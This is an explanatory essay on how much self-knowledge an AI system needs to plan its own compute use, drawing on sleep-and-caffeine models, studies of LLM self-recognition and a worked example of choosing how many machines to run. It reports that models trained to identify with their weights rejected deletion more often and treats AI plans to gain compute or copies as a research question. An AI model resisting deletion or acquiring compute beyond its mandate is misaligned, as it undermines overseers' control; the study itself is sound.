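# How Detailed a Self-Model Must Be to Support Planning About One's Own Compute

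## What is a self-model, and what does it mean for one to be detailed?

A self-model is the part of a system's model of the world that represents the system itself, and that the system can use to predict what will happen to it or what it will do. Self-models vary a lot in detail. A nurse who plans to drink a coffee before a night shift uses a simple one, in which she gets sleepy towards morning and coffee holds off the sleepiness for some hours. A neuroscientist working the same shift may also know which brain receptors caffeine blocks, but will probably drink the same coffee at the same time.

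The contrast also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that can plan could plan to get more computing power or to make better use of what it has, and any such plan relies on some self-model. That model might be as simple as "I am a program, and I do better with more time", or it might include details of the hardware and the system's inner workings. How much detail a plan requires affects whether developers could prevent it by keeping technical facts from the system.

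### Detail is relative to a question

In *Matter, Mind and Models*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1965) proposed that, for an observer B, an object A* models an object A to the extent that B can use A* to answer B's own questions about A. Minsky included the observer deliberately, warning that leaving B out leads to circular definitions or arguments over which features of A are "essential". For example, a railway timetable is a good model of the railway for a passenger but nearly useless to an engineer replacing a bridge.

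A self-model is an observer's model of itself. Minsky writes M* for a man M's model of himself. The man uses M* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. To answer very broad questions, such as what kind of thing he is, he needs a further model, M**, which describes M*.

Whether a self-model is detailed enough therefore depends on the plan it is used for, because the plan determines which questions the planner must use the model to answer. The nurse's model is detailed enough for her to decide when to drink the coffee, but it doesn't help her work out whether a new prescription will interfere with the caffeine, which the neuroscientist is better placed to do.

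Minsky thought that any advanced problem-solver must be able to represent its own goals and resources, so that it can break a problem into parts and divide its effort sensibly among them. This requirement specifies what the self-model must cover, but not how detailed it must be. He saw no paradox in a drastically simplified model or a complete one, because a Turing machine (an abstract, idealised computer) can print a full description of itself and still have capacity left for other calculations. But a machine cannot analyse exactly what it is doing at every step while it does it, because it would never get past the first step. The argument is conceptual and untested by experiment, but it removes the worry that self-modelling is incoherent.

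### Weights, runs and tokens

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections each have a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The trained weights form a very large file of numbers. To use the model, someone has to load this file onto a computer and start a run, a process that applies the weights to one text. An operator can start many runs from the same file at once, each with its own text.

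A run reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It writes them one after another, and each takes another pass of calculation through the network, so longer output uses more compute. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute for 8,000 tokens at sixteen times that for 500. Engineers call this use of a finished model inference, and they mostly do it on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips that can make many such calculations quickly. A system's own compute, in this sense, is the processor time, memory and running copies that carry out its thinking.

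More compute often improves a model's answers because the model can use the extra tokens to work through a problem in steps. A single pass has limited room for calculation, so a model that must answer at once has little chance on a problem with many steps. If it first writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", it can read each step before writing the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to extra compute at the time of use and to refinements after the main stage of training. In the logic tests in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model, which writes long chains of thought, stayed almost perfectly accurate as the tasks got larger. DeepSeek's V3, when it had to answer directly, fell towards chance or zero almost immediately.

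Operators can also run a model several times and then pick or combine the answers. Neither method works everywhere. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks. The useful concept here is the response curve, which gives the chance of success, or the quality of the result, as a function of the compute or time used. Zhou and colleagues measured one for a 32-billion-weight version of R1 on 60 hard competition math problems. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The last drop is only about half a problem, which is weak evidence of a decline, but the same model also declined on 198 graduate-level science questions, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000.

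Stronger models can also gain little from extra compute. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can organise scattered information into hierarchies, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher reasoning setting, and its mean score fell by 1.0 point, which is within the range of noise. Combining three runs tripled the compute and moved the score by at most half a point.

### Four levels of self-knowledge

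What a system can know about itself falls into four levels, according to the kind of fact involved.

| Level | A person on a night shift | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Category: what kind of thing one is | "I am a human being, and human beings need sleep." | "I am a language model running on some computer." |
| Response: how one's results change with time, compute or rest | "I make mistakes after three in the morning, and coffee buys me a few good hours." | "I solve more hard mathematics problems when I write out more steps." |
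| Deployment: where and under what limits one operates | "My shift ends at seven, and the canteen closes at ten." | "The program that started me will stop me after ten minutes, and this account allows four runs." |
| Mechanism: how one works inside | "Caffeine blocks certain receptors in my brain." | "Certain directions in my internal activity mark a message as my own." |

A functional self-model contains only the first two levels. The nurse has one, plus whatever she knows about the ward. A system doesn't have to acquire the levels in order. For example, a neuroscientist on her first night in an unfamiliar hospital knows about the receptors but not where to find coffee.

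*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI example of mechanistic self-knowledge. The researchers presented the same text as the model's own message, a user's message or a system instruction, and examined the activity inside 25 models with publicly available weights. In 13 of them, the activity distinguished the model's own message from the same text in the other roles. Seven of those could also tell, when asked, that the message was theirs. When the researchers overwrote the distinguishing activity in six such models, the models stopped claiming their own messages. The researchers thus gained mechanistic knowledge of these models, which had been using the mechanism without needing to be able to describe it.

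Researchers can test the less technical levels by asking questions. In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Laine et al. (2024) asked 16 language models more than 13,000 questions. Among other things, the models had to predict their own behaviour and distinguish internal tests from real use (deployment). Every model beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far from the human baseline on certain tasks. Those models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

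### Grain and accuracy

The grain of a self-model is how fine its distinctions are, which is separate from whether it is true. "Coffee keeps me awake" is coarse and, for most people, true. Someone else may believe that coffee works because its heat thins the blood, which then reaches the front of the brain eleven minutes sooner, and that iced coffee therefore does nothing. This belief is much more detailed, but it is wrong. A coarse belief can also be wrong. Minsky thought, for example, that when people can find no rules in part of their own thinking, they attribute it to a "will", about which they can say nothing definite, because they cannot bear to attribute it to compulsion or chance.

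In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) produced something close to the detailed false case in AI. They took five openly available models and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version was taught that it was its weight file and would end when no copy existed. Another was taught that it was a single running process and would end with that process, even if someone replayed the whole conversation elsewhere. The remaining versions identified with their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each account gave exact conditions for survival that conflict with the others, so at most one can be right about a given model. Perhaps none is, if there is no fact about what the model's "I" refers to.

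The accounts still influenced choices. Versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, although the dialogues contained no preferences or intentions. These were choices between options in written scenarios, and no weights were deleted. Even so, the result is a problem for measuring self-knowledge by how much detail a system can recite.

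### Knowing about a system and knowing that one is that system

A model can have detailed and accurate facts about itself and still fail to use them in a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), in *Self-Awareness*, a proposal for tests that he first wrote at OpenAI in 2022, distinguishes three abilities that the word "self-awareness" can refer to. Self-knowledge is what a model knows about the system that bears its name, such as that it is a neural network. Introspection is knowledge of oneself by direct access, without inference from data that outsiders also have. One could test for it by asking two similar models to predict which questions each will get right, and checking whether a model predicts its own answers better than the other's. Self-location is the ability to connect facts about a named system to the knowledge that "this system is me". A model with this ability will do what it learns the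 system of its name ought to do, whereas a model without it only learns another fact about the world.

Kokotajlo illustrates the division with imaginary systems. OracleBot is a model that only predicts text. Its training data contains so much about OracleBot that it has extensive self-knowledge. It can predict what tools for inspecting a model's internals would show, and does so more accurately for itself than for other models, which makes it introspective. But it has no concept of itself, and he compares its mind to a beautiful, detailed map with no "you are here" marker. HelperBot books flights and edits documents. It cannot introspect, but its training on tasks rewarded it for doing what HelperBot should do given HelperBot's limits, so facts about HelperBot change its behaviour. GamerFriend's creators removed facts about neural networks from its training data, but it still becomes chattier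 as soon as someone mentions that its reward now favours long conversations.

Suppose OracleBot and HelperBot each read that the system with their name does better with twice the thinking time. HelperBot has a reason to take longer. OracleBot could answer questions about this finding and write an excellent plan for OracleBot if asked, but nothing connects that plan to what it does next. *“Borges and I” and “I”* (Perry, 2007) describes a similar human case, a story by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda in which a soldier loses his memory in battle, goes to university and writes a biography of a famous war hero, not knowing that he is the hero. He may know more about the hero than anyone alive, but he would not act on a letter ordering the hero to report for duty.

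There is some evidence that the link is separate from knowledge in real models too. Li and colleagues found no relation between a model's ability to recognise its own messages and its score on a graduate-level science test, though recognising a message in a chat is a narrow kind of self-location. Laine et al. found that models trained further as assistants did better than their original versions on questions about themselves and their situation, but not on general knowledge, which is what one would expect from HelperBot's history.

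Self-location also involves how far "me" extends. Hao and Ho found that fewer than 1% of the original models' answers treated an identical copy running elsewhere as "me", compared with 70% for versions that identified with their weights after training. Whether a model counts a second copy as more compute for itself or as somebody else's may therefore depend on such training.

Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, doubt that action needs self-locating beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes their example, in which Mike and a friend both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and both want Mike to drop and roll. Only Mike drops, and on their view this is because only he can make Mike's body do it, not because he has a special belief about himself. Engineers could similarly wire a predictor so that whatever it recommends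 for "OracleBot" immediately happens to the machine it runs on. Critics reply that ability may explain a single act but still leave out much of ordinary deliberation, in which one individual's prospects and abilities keep coming up. Kokotajlo's argument holds either way, since it requires only some connection between the facts and the behaviour, and OracleBot has neither the belief nor the wiring.

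### Forming a plan, choosing between plans and carrying one out

*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) describes a guidebook writer who wants to leave the wilderness and knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, trail by trail. He is standing beside Gilmore Lake, but he cannot tell whether it is that lake or one of two others. He does not move until he comes to believe that this is the trail in his book, and more facts about the route would not have helped him.

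A system may need very little self-knowledge to think of a plan that would serve its goal. If it knows that it is a program and does better with more time, it can already think of asking for more time. To choose well between plans, it needs more detailed knowledge of its response curve. On a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that the best length of reasoning ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest. A model that knew only that longer is better would use too many tokens on the easy problems and sometimes abandon a correct answer. It could choose better with a rough sense of difficulty, without knowing about its weights or chips.

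Carrying out a plan requires different knowledge from choosing one. The nurse may choose the right drink at the right hour and then find the canteen shut. A system that correctly prefers a second run still has to know which command starts one, on which machine, and whether its account has permission.

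## How do people plan around sleep and caffeine without knowing about neurons?

People knew when to drink coffee long before anyone knew why it worked. Sufis in fifteenth-century Yemen drank it to stay awake through their night prayers. The German chemist Friedlieb Runge isolated caffeine around 1819, but this did not explain how it worked. In 1970 Albert Sattin and Theodore Rall found that caffeine and its chemical relatives blocked the effect of adenosine on slices of guinea pig brain. Adenosine builds up in the brain during waking and dampens activity there. In 1981 Solomon Snyder and colleagues linked the stimulant effect of these compounds in mice to how strongly they bind to adenosine receptors. By 2005 researchers had shown that caffeine does not keep mice awake if they lack the A2A adenosine receptor.

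The Sufis' practice therefore came about five centuries before its explanation, and people still adopt some habits before researchers have tested them. In Spain, for example, people commonly have a coffee and then a short siesta after lunch, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether the combination helps (Worthington, 2025). Such habits need only a functional self-model like the nurse's.

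### Sleep pressure and the clock

The best-known scientific account of when people get sleepy, the two-process model, does not include neurons either. The Zurich pharmacologist Alexander Borbély published it in 1982. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) traces it to recordings of slow brain waves in sleeping animals. The waves were strong at the start of sleep and then faded, and they were stronger after the animals had gone without sleep. In people, the fading followed an exponential curve. Borbély treated the waves as a measure of a "sleep pressure" that waking increases and sleep reduces.

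The first process is this pressure, written H and running from 0 to 1. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* gives it in a simple form, with two time constants that researchers estimated from eight healthy people:

- awake: dH/dt = (1 − H)/18.2, so H climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly;
- asleep: dH/dt = −H/4.2, so H falls towards 0, about four times as fast.

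Time is in hours. For someone who sleeps eight hours a day, these equations settle into a cycle in which sleep pressure is 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. If that person stays up all night, it reaches 0.76 after 24 hours awake.

The second process is a clock with a period of about a day. Sleepiness is the pressure minus a clock term, which swings between roughly −0.13 in the small hours and 0.13 in the early evening. If someone gets up at seven in the morning and stays awake, the pressure is 0.73 at five the next morning, and the clock raises sleepiness to about 0.86. By one in the afternoon the pressure has risen to 0.83, but the clock now lowers sleepiness, so they are less sleepy than they were at five. This is why people who work through the night often feel better the next day, though they have been awake for longer.

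*The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* recounts that Serge Daan, Domien Beersma and Borbély added two thresholds to the model in 1984. A person falls asleep spontaneously when sleep pressure reaches the upper threshold and wakes when it falls to the lower one.

The two-process model doesn't specify what sleep pressure consists of. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* describes the pressure as the accumulation of "unspecified sleep-promoting substances" and notes that models at this level do not usually tie their variables to particular bodily measurements. The model is also not entirely right, though it has been good enough to build on. In *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, Dijk (2026) reviews forty years of human experiments and finds some results that support the model and others that contradict it.

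### Adding caffeine

A US Army research group led by Jaques Reifman turned the model into a planning tool. The group measures impairment with the psychomotor vigilance test, a ten-minute task in which people press a button each time a signal appears, at random intervals. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

Ramakrishnan, Laxminarayan and colleagues (2014), in *Dose-dependent model of caffeine effects on human vigilance during total sleep deprivation*, first used the two processes to predict how many lapses a sleepless person would have without caffeine. They then multiplied that number by a factor between 0 and 1:

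g = 1 / (1 + M·e^(−kt))

Here t is the number of hours since the dose, and M is the strength of the effect, which is proportional to the dose. The effect wears off at rate k, which is lower for larger doses because the body clears them more slowly. The factor is 1 when caffeine has no effect and 0 when it removes the impairment completely. With the values from one of the two experiments, 100 mg initially cuts the number of lapses to a half, 200 mg to a third and 300 mg to a quarter. Each further 100 mg does less than the one before, so the factor can serve as a response curve for coffee.

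The model has eight fitted numbers, five for sleep loss and three for caffeine. Some have a biological meaning. M, for example, depends on how much caffeine reaches the blood and how widely it spreads through the body, but the researchers didn't need these quantities separately, so they fitted one number that covers them all.

They tested the model by fitting it to one experiment and predicting the results of another. In the first, 48 young adults stayed awake for 29 hours and chewed gum containing 0, 50, 100 or 200 mg of caffeine at 3, 5 and 7 a.m. In the second, 16 adults did much the same on four separate visits, with doses up to 300 mg. The model fitted to the second experiment predicted the number of lapses after the first 200 mg dose in the first experiment with an average error of 4.7, compared with 16.6 for a model that ignored caffeine. The improvement was much smaller for repeated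 low doses, about 17% for 50 mg.

*Incorporation of caffeine into a quantitative model of fatigue and sleep*, by Puckeridge, Fulcher and colleagues, had already modeled groups of sleep-promoting and wake-promoting neurons and caffeine's action on them. By Ramakrishnan and colleagues' count, that model had 21 parameters, too many to fit to one person from limited data, and its developers had checked the caffeine effects only against people's ratings of their own sleepiness. The two models served different purposes, so this does not settle which is truer. But the coarser model was the one the Army group could adapt to an individual.

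### Letting a program choose the doses

*2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a website that predicts the effect of a sleep and caffeine schedule and also finds the best one. The user enters when she will sleep, when she must be alert, how much impairment she will accept and how much caffeine she is willing to take in 24 hours. The program then searches for a caffeine schedule that keeps impairment low in the chosen hours, giving equal weight to the total impairment above the limit and the worst impairment at any moment. It considers only doses of 100, 200 or 300 mg, taken on the hour and at least two hours apart, and it keeps the caffeine in the blood below the peak that a single 400 mg dose would cause. Where it can, it uses the least caffeine needed to keep impairment low.

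Reifman and colleagues compared the program's caffeine schedules with the Army's advice in four simulated situations. In one, a soldier stays awake for 30 hours and must be alert from midnight to 1 p.m. The Army recommends 200 mg every four hours. The program's schedule used the same 800 mg total but gave it over seven hours around the body clock's low point. This reduced the predicted worst slowing of reaction time, measured against a well-rested 270 milliseconds, from 108 to 69 milliseconds. It also eliminated 3.4 hours of predicted impairment comparable to a blood alcohol level of 0.06%. Across the four situations, average impairment fell by 36% to 94%.

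Some of the percentages make the program look better than it was. For people who slept five hours a night and worked a morning shift, a 50% improvement meant 4 milliseconds instead of 8, so the Army's rule was already close to the best available. The group also scored both schedules with its own model, as in two related papers. *Caffeine dosing strategies to optimize alertness during sleep loss* (2018) reports up to 64% better predicted performance from the same amount of caffeine, or equal performance with up to 65% less. In *When to sleep and consume caffeine to boost alertness* (2024), Vital-Lopez, Doty and Reifman also let the program choose the sleep times. They predicted an average 63% reduction in impairment, 24 percentage points better than the Army's rule.

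The better evidence comes from people who followed the advice. *2B-Alert App 2.0* (Vital-Lopez, Doty and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that kept 21 people awake for 62 hours. Over the first 36 hours, each person took reaction tests on a phone, and the app used the results to estimate how badly that person tolerated sleep loss. It then recommended the least caffeine that should hold their average reaction time at 270 milliseconds for six hours, starting at hour 44. Five people got no caffeine, eleven got 100 to 400 mg and five got 500 to 800 mg. They stayed at the target about 80% of the time, whatever their dose. Since everyone followed the app, we can't tell how they would have done on a standard dose. Tundra Space's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of the 2B-Alert Caffeine Optimization Algorithm* lists a 180-person trial that makes this comparison, with an end date of March 2026.

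### Coffee at 22:00 or at 02:00

A small example needs even less detail than the app uses. The nurse on the night shift has one coffee, containing about 100 mg of caffeine. She makes most of her mistakes after 03:00, finishes work at 07:00 and goes to bed at 09:00. The canteen closes at 22:00, so she can drink the coffee then or save it in a flask until 02:00. If the amount of caffeine in her body halves every five hours, 100 × 0.5^(t/5) mg is left t hours after she drinks it.

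| Time | Left from a coffee at 22:00 | Left from a coffee at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 50 mg | 87 mg |
| 05:00 | 38 mg | 66 mg |
| 07:00 | 29 mg | 50 mg |
| 09:00 (bed) | 22 mg | 38 mg |

The later coffee leaves 1.7 times as much caffeine in her body at every hour after she drinks it, which helps her until seven but may disturb her sleep at nine. Experiments give a rough idea of whether the 38 mg left at bedtime matters. *Caffeine can disrupt your sleep* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a study in which 100 mg had no significant effect on sleep if people took it at least four hours before bed, while 400 mg disrupted sleep even twelve hours ahead. She would be drinking hers seven hours before bed, so if the finding also applies to daytime sleep, 02:00 is the better choice. With four cups, neither time would be safe.

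Five hours is only a typical figure. The Sleep Foundation puts the half-life anywhere between 2 and 12 hours, depending on the person. The later coffee leaves four times as much caffeine as the earlier one at a half-life of 2 hours, and 1.3 times as much at 12 hours. Because it always leaves more, her own half-life doesn't change which coffee is better during the shift. It does matter for her sleep, because at 12 hours she would still have 67 mg in her blood at nine. In the Army group's formula, the effect wears off faster than the blood level falls, and the 02:00 coffee would prevent about 22% of her lapses at five o'clock, compared with about 5% for the 22:00 coffee. These numbers differ a good deal from those in the table, but the 02:00 coffee is still the better choice.

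### When the feeling of sleepiness misleads

The nurse's plan depends on knowing when she makes mistakes. People were poor judges of this in the most cited experiment on lost sleep. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights in a row, and kept another 13 awake for three nights. Staff monitored them all in a laboratory.

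The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline, but lapses rose day after day in the other two groups. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a company's summary of the experiment, two weeks of six-hour nights left people's attention and working memory as poor as a whole night without sleep did, and the worst results under restriction matched those after two nights without sleep. People's ratings of their own sleepiness jumped in the first days, then barely rose, and did not reliably separate the four-hour group from the six-hour group. By the second week, people whose performance was still getting worse felt only slightly sleepier than before.

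The two-process model fails here too. In the equations above, a person who cuts down from eight hours of sleep to six wakes with a pressure of 0.15 after the first short night, 0.16 after the second, and 0.17 after each one that follows. This implies that the damage levels off within days. *A new mathematical model for the homeostatic effects of sleep loss* (2009) confirms that the two-process model, when extended to waking performance, does not predict the effects of chronic restriction.

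Counting hours awake worked better than relying on how sleepy one feels. Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours is over that limit by about 2.2 hours a day, or 30 hours after two weeks. To use the rule, a person needs only a sleep diary and some subtraction. The participants' self-model was inaccurate because it relied on a feeling that adapts, not because it was too coarse. A coarse self-model based on counted hours or a ten-minute reaction test would have corrected the error.

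Later studies differ on whether sleepiness ratings level off over a run of short nights. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, a study of healthy young men, average sleepiness on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.7 by the fourth day of short nights and was still 4.7 on the seventh. But *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares several such experiments, and in one of them sleepiness hardly changed after the first six-hour night and then built up strongly.

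The steady decline in performance is also debatable. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for a week. Lapses climbed steadily at three hours, but at five and seven hours reaction speed dropped and then seemed to level off. A week may be too short to see a slow decline, or the decline may depend on how little people sleep. In an exchange about the original paper, the sleep researcher Charles Czeisler distinguished staying awake for one long stretch from repeated short nights, and Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) replied that a single measure, accumulated excess wakefulness, covers both.

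The rule "coffee keeps me awake" also has a hidden condition. According to the review *Sleep deprivation*, caffeine helps at first, but after more than three short nights it may leave people sleepier and less attentive than a placebo would. People usually test the rule after one bad night, when it is true. The rule doesn't include this limit, so someone who has slept five hours a night all week could rely on it when it may no longer hold.

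### What knowledge of the mechanism added

Knowing about adenosine has let drug companies develop medicines that coffee drinkers could not have worked out, such as istradefylline, which blocks A2A receptors and treats Parkinson's disease. Work on orexin, a brain chemical that promotes waking, led to the sleeping pill suvorexant. A pharmacologist who knows how the body handles caffeine can also answer the nurse's earlier question about a new prescription. The antidepressant fluvoxamine, for example, blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down most caffeine, so a single cup lasts far longer. The pharmacologist can predict this before anyone has tried the combination. Once someone has tested it, though, patients can simply read in the leaflet that they should drink less coffee.

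Research on mechanisms has also partly explained why people differ. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that vulnerability to lost sleep differs between people in a consistent, trait-like way. The biological basis was then unknown, but later research traced part of the difference to the adenosine system. The Army's app accounts for these differences without that knowledge, by testing each person for a day and a half. A genetic test might one day give the same information sooner, but people can already measure it without one.

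A mechanistic model seems most likely to improve on the coarse models in predicting the damage that builds up slowly over weeks. *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance* (Phillips, Klerman and Butler, 2017) presents a model based on adenosine and its receptors, both of which increase in parts of the brain with sleep loss. The receptors could account for the slower changes that the two-process model lacks. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* compares four models, including an adenosine-based one, with actual performance in a simulated space mission with 45 days of restricted sleep. All four predicted more lapses than the crew had. After rescaling, they matched the average day reasonably well, but after five-hour nights all four were inaccurate at midday and before bed. Modeling the chemistry brought no clear gain in predicting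 lapses in this one mission with a small crew, but a better mechanistic model may still improve the predictions.

### Where the human case is a poor guide

People have advantages in this kind of planning that an AI system may not have. A coffee drinker keeps the same body for decades and sees a result every day. If she drinks coffee too late on Tuesday, she lies awake that night and remembers it on Wednesday. A run of a language model usually ends with its task, and the next run starts without any memory of it unless someone has stored notes. The model's makers may also replace it with a version that has a different response curve. Human bodies have responded to caffeine in much the same way since the Sufis were drinking coffee, so people had centuries of shared experience to learn from before the first experiment.

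Part of what looks like planning is also just habit prompted by sleepiness. A tired person wants coffee or a bed whether or not she has any theory of herself. Language models have no known counterpart to sleepiness. They might therefore miss a shortage that a person would feel, though they also wouldn't be relying on a feeling that becomes a poor guide after a week of short nights. How well they judge their own results has to be measured.

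In other respects the comparison favours AI systems. Two copies of a model are far more alike than two nurses, so a measurement of one copy holds for the other under the same conditions. A model can also read published measurements of itself, provided it can tell that they are about it. Users of the Army's website similarly get their response curve from a web page, where Reifman's group made available an estimate based on laboratory studies, rather than learning it from their own coffee drinking.

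These human plans are also limited in scope. Coffee changes the alertness of one brain by a limited amount for a few hours, and the nurse cannot run a second copy of herself to cover another ward. A plan about compute can involve copies, faster chips or another machine. The history of coffee is good evidence that a planner can time and ration a resource with a functional self-model, but it has little bearing on what a planner would need to know to copy itself or move to another machine.

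## What is the least a planner must know about itself to plan its use of compute?

Coffee drinkers could plan without a theory of the brain because their plans depended on only a few facts about what coffee did to them. Researchers who build planning programs have asked more generally which details a planner can leave out of its model without making its plans worse. Most of their results concern models of things outside the planner, such as a board game, but some carry over to a system's model of itself.

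### When two models are equally good for planning

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, a planner's model has two parts. It gives the reward for each action in each state of the world, and the chances of each state that may come next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function gives each state a number for the total reward that the planner expects from there on. Planners often compare policies by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

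new value of a state = average of (reward now + γ × old value of the next state)

The average is over the actions the policy might take and the next states the model predicts. γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should distinguish between models only by the policies and value functions they will use them with. It calls two models value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will make the same plans with either model, so it may as well use whichever is simpler to learn or store.

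The planner loses this freedom as it considers more options. In a world with ten states and two actions, where the planner already knows the rewards, a complete model of how actions change the state has 180 free numbers, because each of the 20 pairs of state and action needs nine probabilities (the tenth follows, since they add up to 1). If the model only has to give correct updates for two policies and five value functions, none of them a combination of the others, Grimm and colleagues' formula implies that up to 100 of those numbers can still vary. With ten value functions, none can vary, and only the true model gives correct updates.

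They also proved that a program trained to predict the world as closely as it can may end up with a model that isn't value equivalent to the truth, even when it could have represented one that is. A planner with limited memory can therefore plan worse if it tries to get everything roughly right.

The best-known planner of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, a game-playing program described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that MuZero's model is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves, not to reproduce the next state of the game. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) later relaxed the requirement, so that each policy need only have the same value in the model as in the real environment. Many models meet this requirement even when it covers every possible policy, and planning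 with any of them leads to the best policy.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model generally can't evaluate policies accurately, especially policies unlike those that produced its training data. MuZero plays well partly because its learned policy steers the search toward moves where the model is more accurate. A self-model learned from ordinary use could have the same weakness. If a system has only ever run as a single copy, its self-model might work for everyday decisions but fail when the system considers running a thousand copies.

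### Applying this to a self-model

Suppose a system has to decide how many machines to run on a task. A solved task is worth 100, and each machine after the first costs 5. Nothing follows the task, so there is no later value to add, and the update for n machines is simply

100 × p(n) − 5 × (n − 1)

where p(n) is the chance that n machines solve the task. This p(n) is the system's response curve. Its weights, circuits and chips affect the result only through p(n), so any two descriptions of its insides that yield the same response curve support the same plan.

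For example, one system may believe that extra machines help because each tries a different approach, while another may believe that they help because they check one another's work. If both systems expect the same p(n), they will ask for the same number of machines, whichever is right. Their predictions would differ only if they considered another policy, such as running the machines without letting them exchange messages. The system that believes in checking would expect this to remove the benefit, and the other would not.

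Now suppose that one machine succeeds with probability 0.20 and each doubling adds 0.15.

| Machines | Chance of success | Added value over one machine | Cost of extra machines | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 60 | 75 | −15 |

Four machines is the best choice. Each doubling adds 15 to the expected value, but the cost of doubling rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, so the system should stop when the next doubling would cost more than 15.

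The system can make the right choice with a rather inaccurate belief about itself. It will go from two machines to four if it thinks a doubling adds more than 0.10 to its chance of success, since that gain is worth more than the cost of 10. It will stop at four if it thinks a doubling adds less than 0.20. Any belief between 0.10 and 0.20 therefore leads to the same choice as the true figure of 0.15.

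| Believed gain per doubling | Machines it asks for | Actual net gain | Loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

If the system believed the gain was even larger, up to 0.70, it would ask for four machines again. It would expect to succeed at least 80% of the time with four, which leaves too little room for improvement to justify another four. It would make the right choice because of a badly wrong belief, so a good choice is weak evidence of an accurate self-model.

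To make this choice, the system doesn't need to know that one machine succeeds 20% of the time, because that figure raises the value of every option equally. It would need the figure to choose between this task and another. For this choice, it does need to know the price of a machine and the value of a solved task, but those are facts about the outside world.

### More decisions need a finer self-model

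The range of harmless beliefs narrows when the system uses the same belief for several decisions. At a price of 2 per machine, eight machines is best, and the system chooses eight if it believes that a doubling adds between 0.08 and 0.16 to its chance of success. At a price of 7, four is best, and it chooses four for any belief between 0.14 and 0.66. Among beliefs near the truth, only those between 0.14 and 0.16 lead to the right choice at all three prices, 2, 5 and 7. Beliefs between 0.30 and 0.36 also do, but only by the same kind of accident as before, because the chance of success can't go above 1. Similarly, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks when a planner considers more policies.

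Having more options also narrows the range of beliefs that lead to the best choice. If the system can ask for any whole number of machines at a price of 5, four is still best, but among beliefs near the truth, only those between about 0.12 and 0.155 lead it to choose four. Neighbouring options are nearly tied, though, so beliefs just outside the range usually reduce the net gain only slightly, and only large errors cause large losses. For example, a system that believes 0.16 asks for five machines and gets a net gain of 14.8 instead of 15.

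So far, the system knew the shape of its response curve and was wrong only about its steepness. An error in the shape can be harder to notice. Suppose the system assumes that its copies succeed or fail independently and that it can always recognise a correct answer. It will expect n machines to succeed with probability 1 − 0.8^n, which is 0.36 for two machines, 0.59 for four and 0.83 for eight. It will then ask for eight machines and lose 5.

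A test with two machines would hardly reveal the mistake of assuming that copies fail independently, because the true chance of success is 0.35 and the expected chance is 0.36. With four machines the chances are 0.50 and 0.59, and the system would need more than a hundred trials to tell them apart with confidence. The assumption is risky because copies of one model share their weights, so they are likely to share many mistakes. But the system can correct the mistake by measuring the response curve better, without knowing why its copies fail together.

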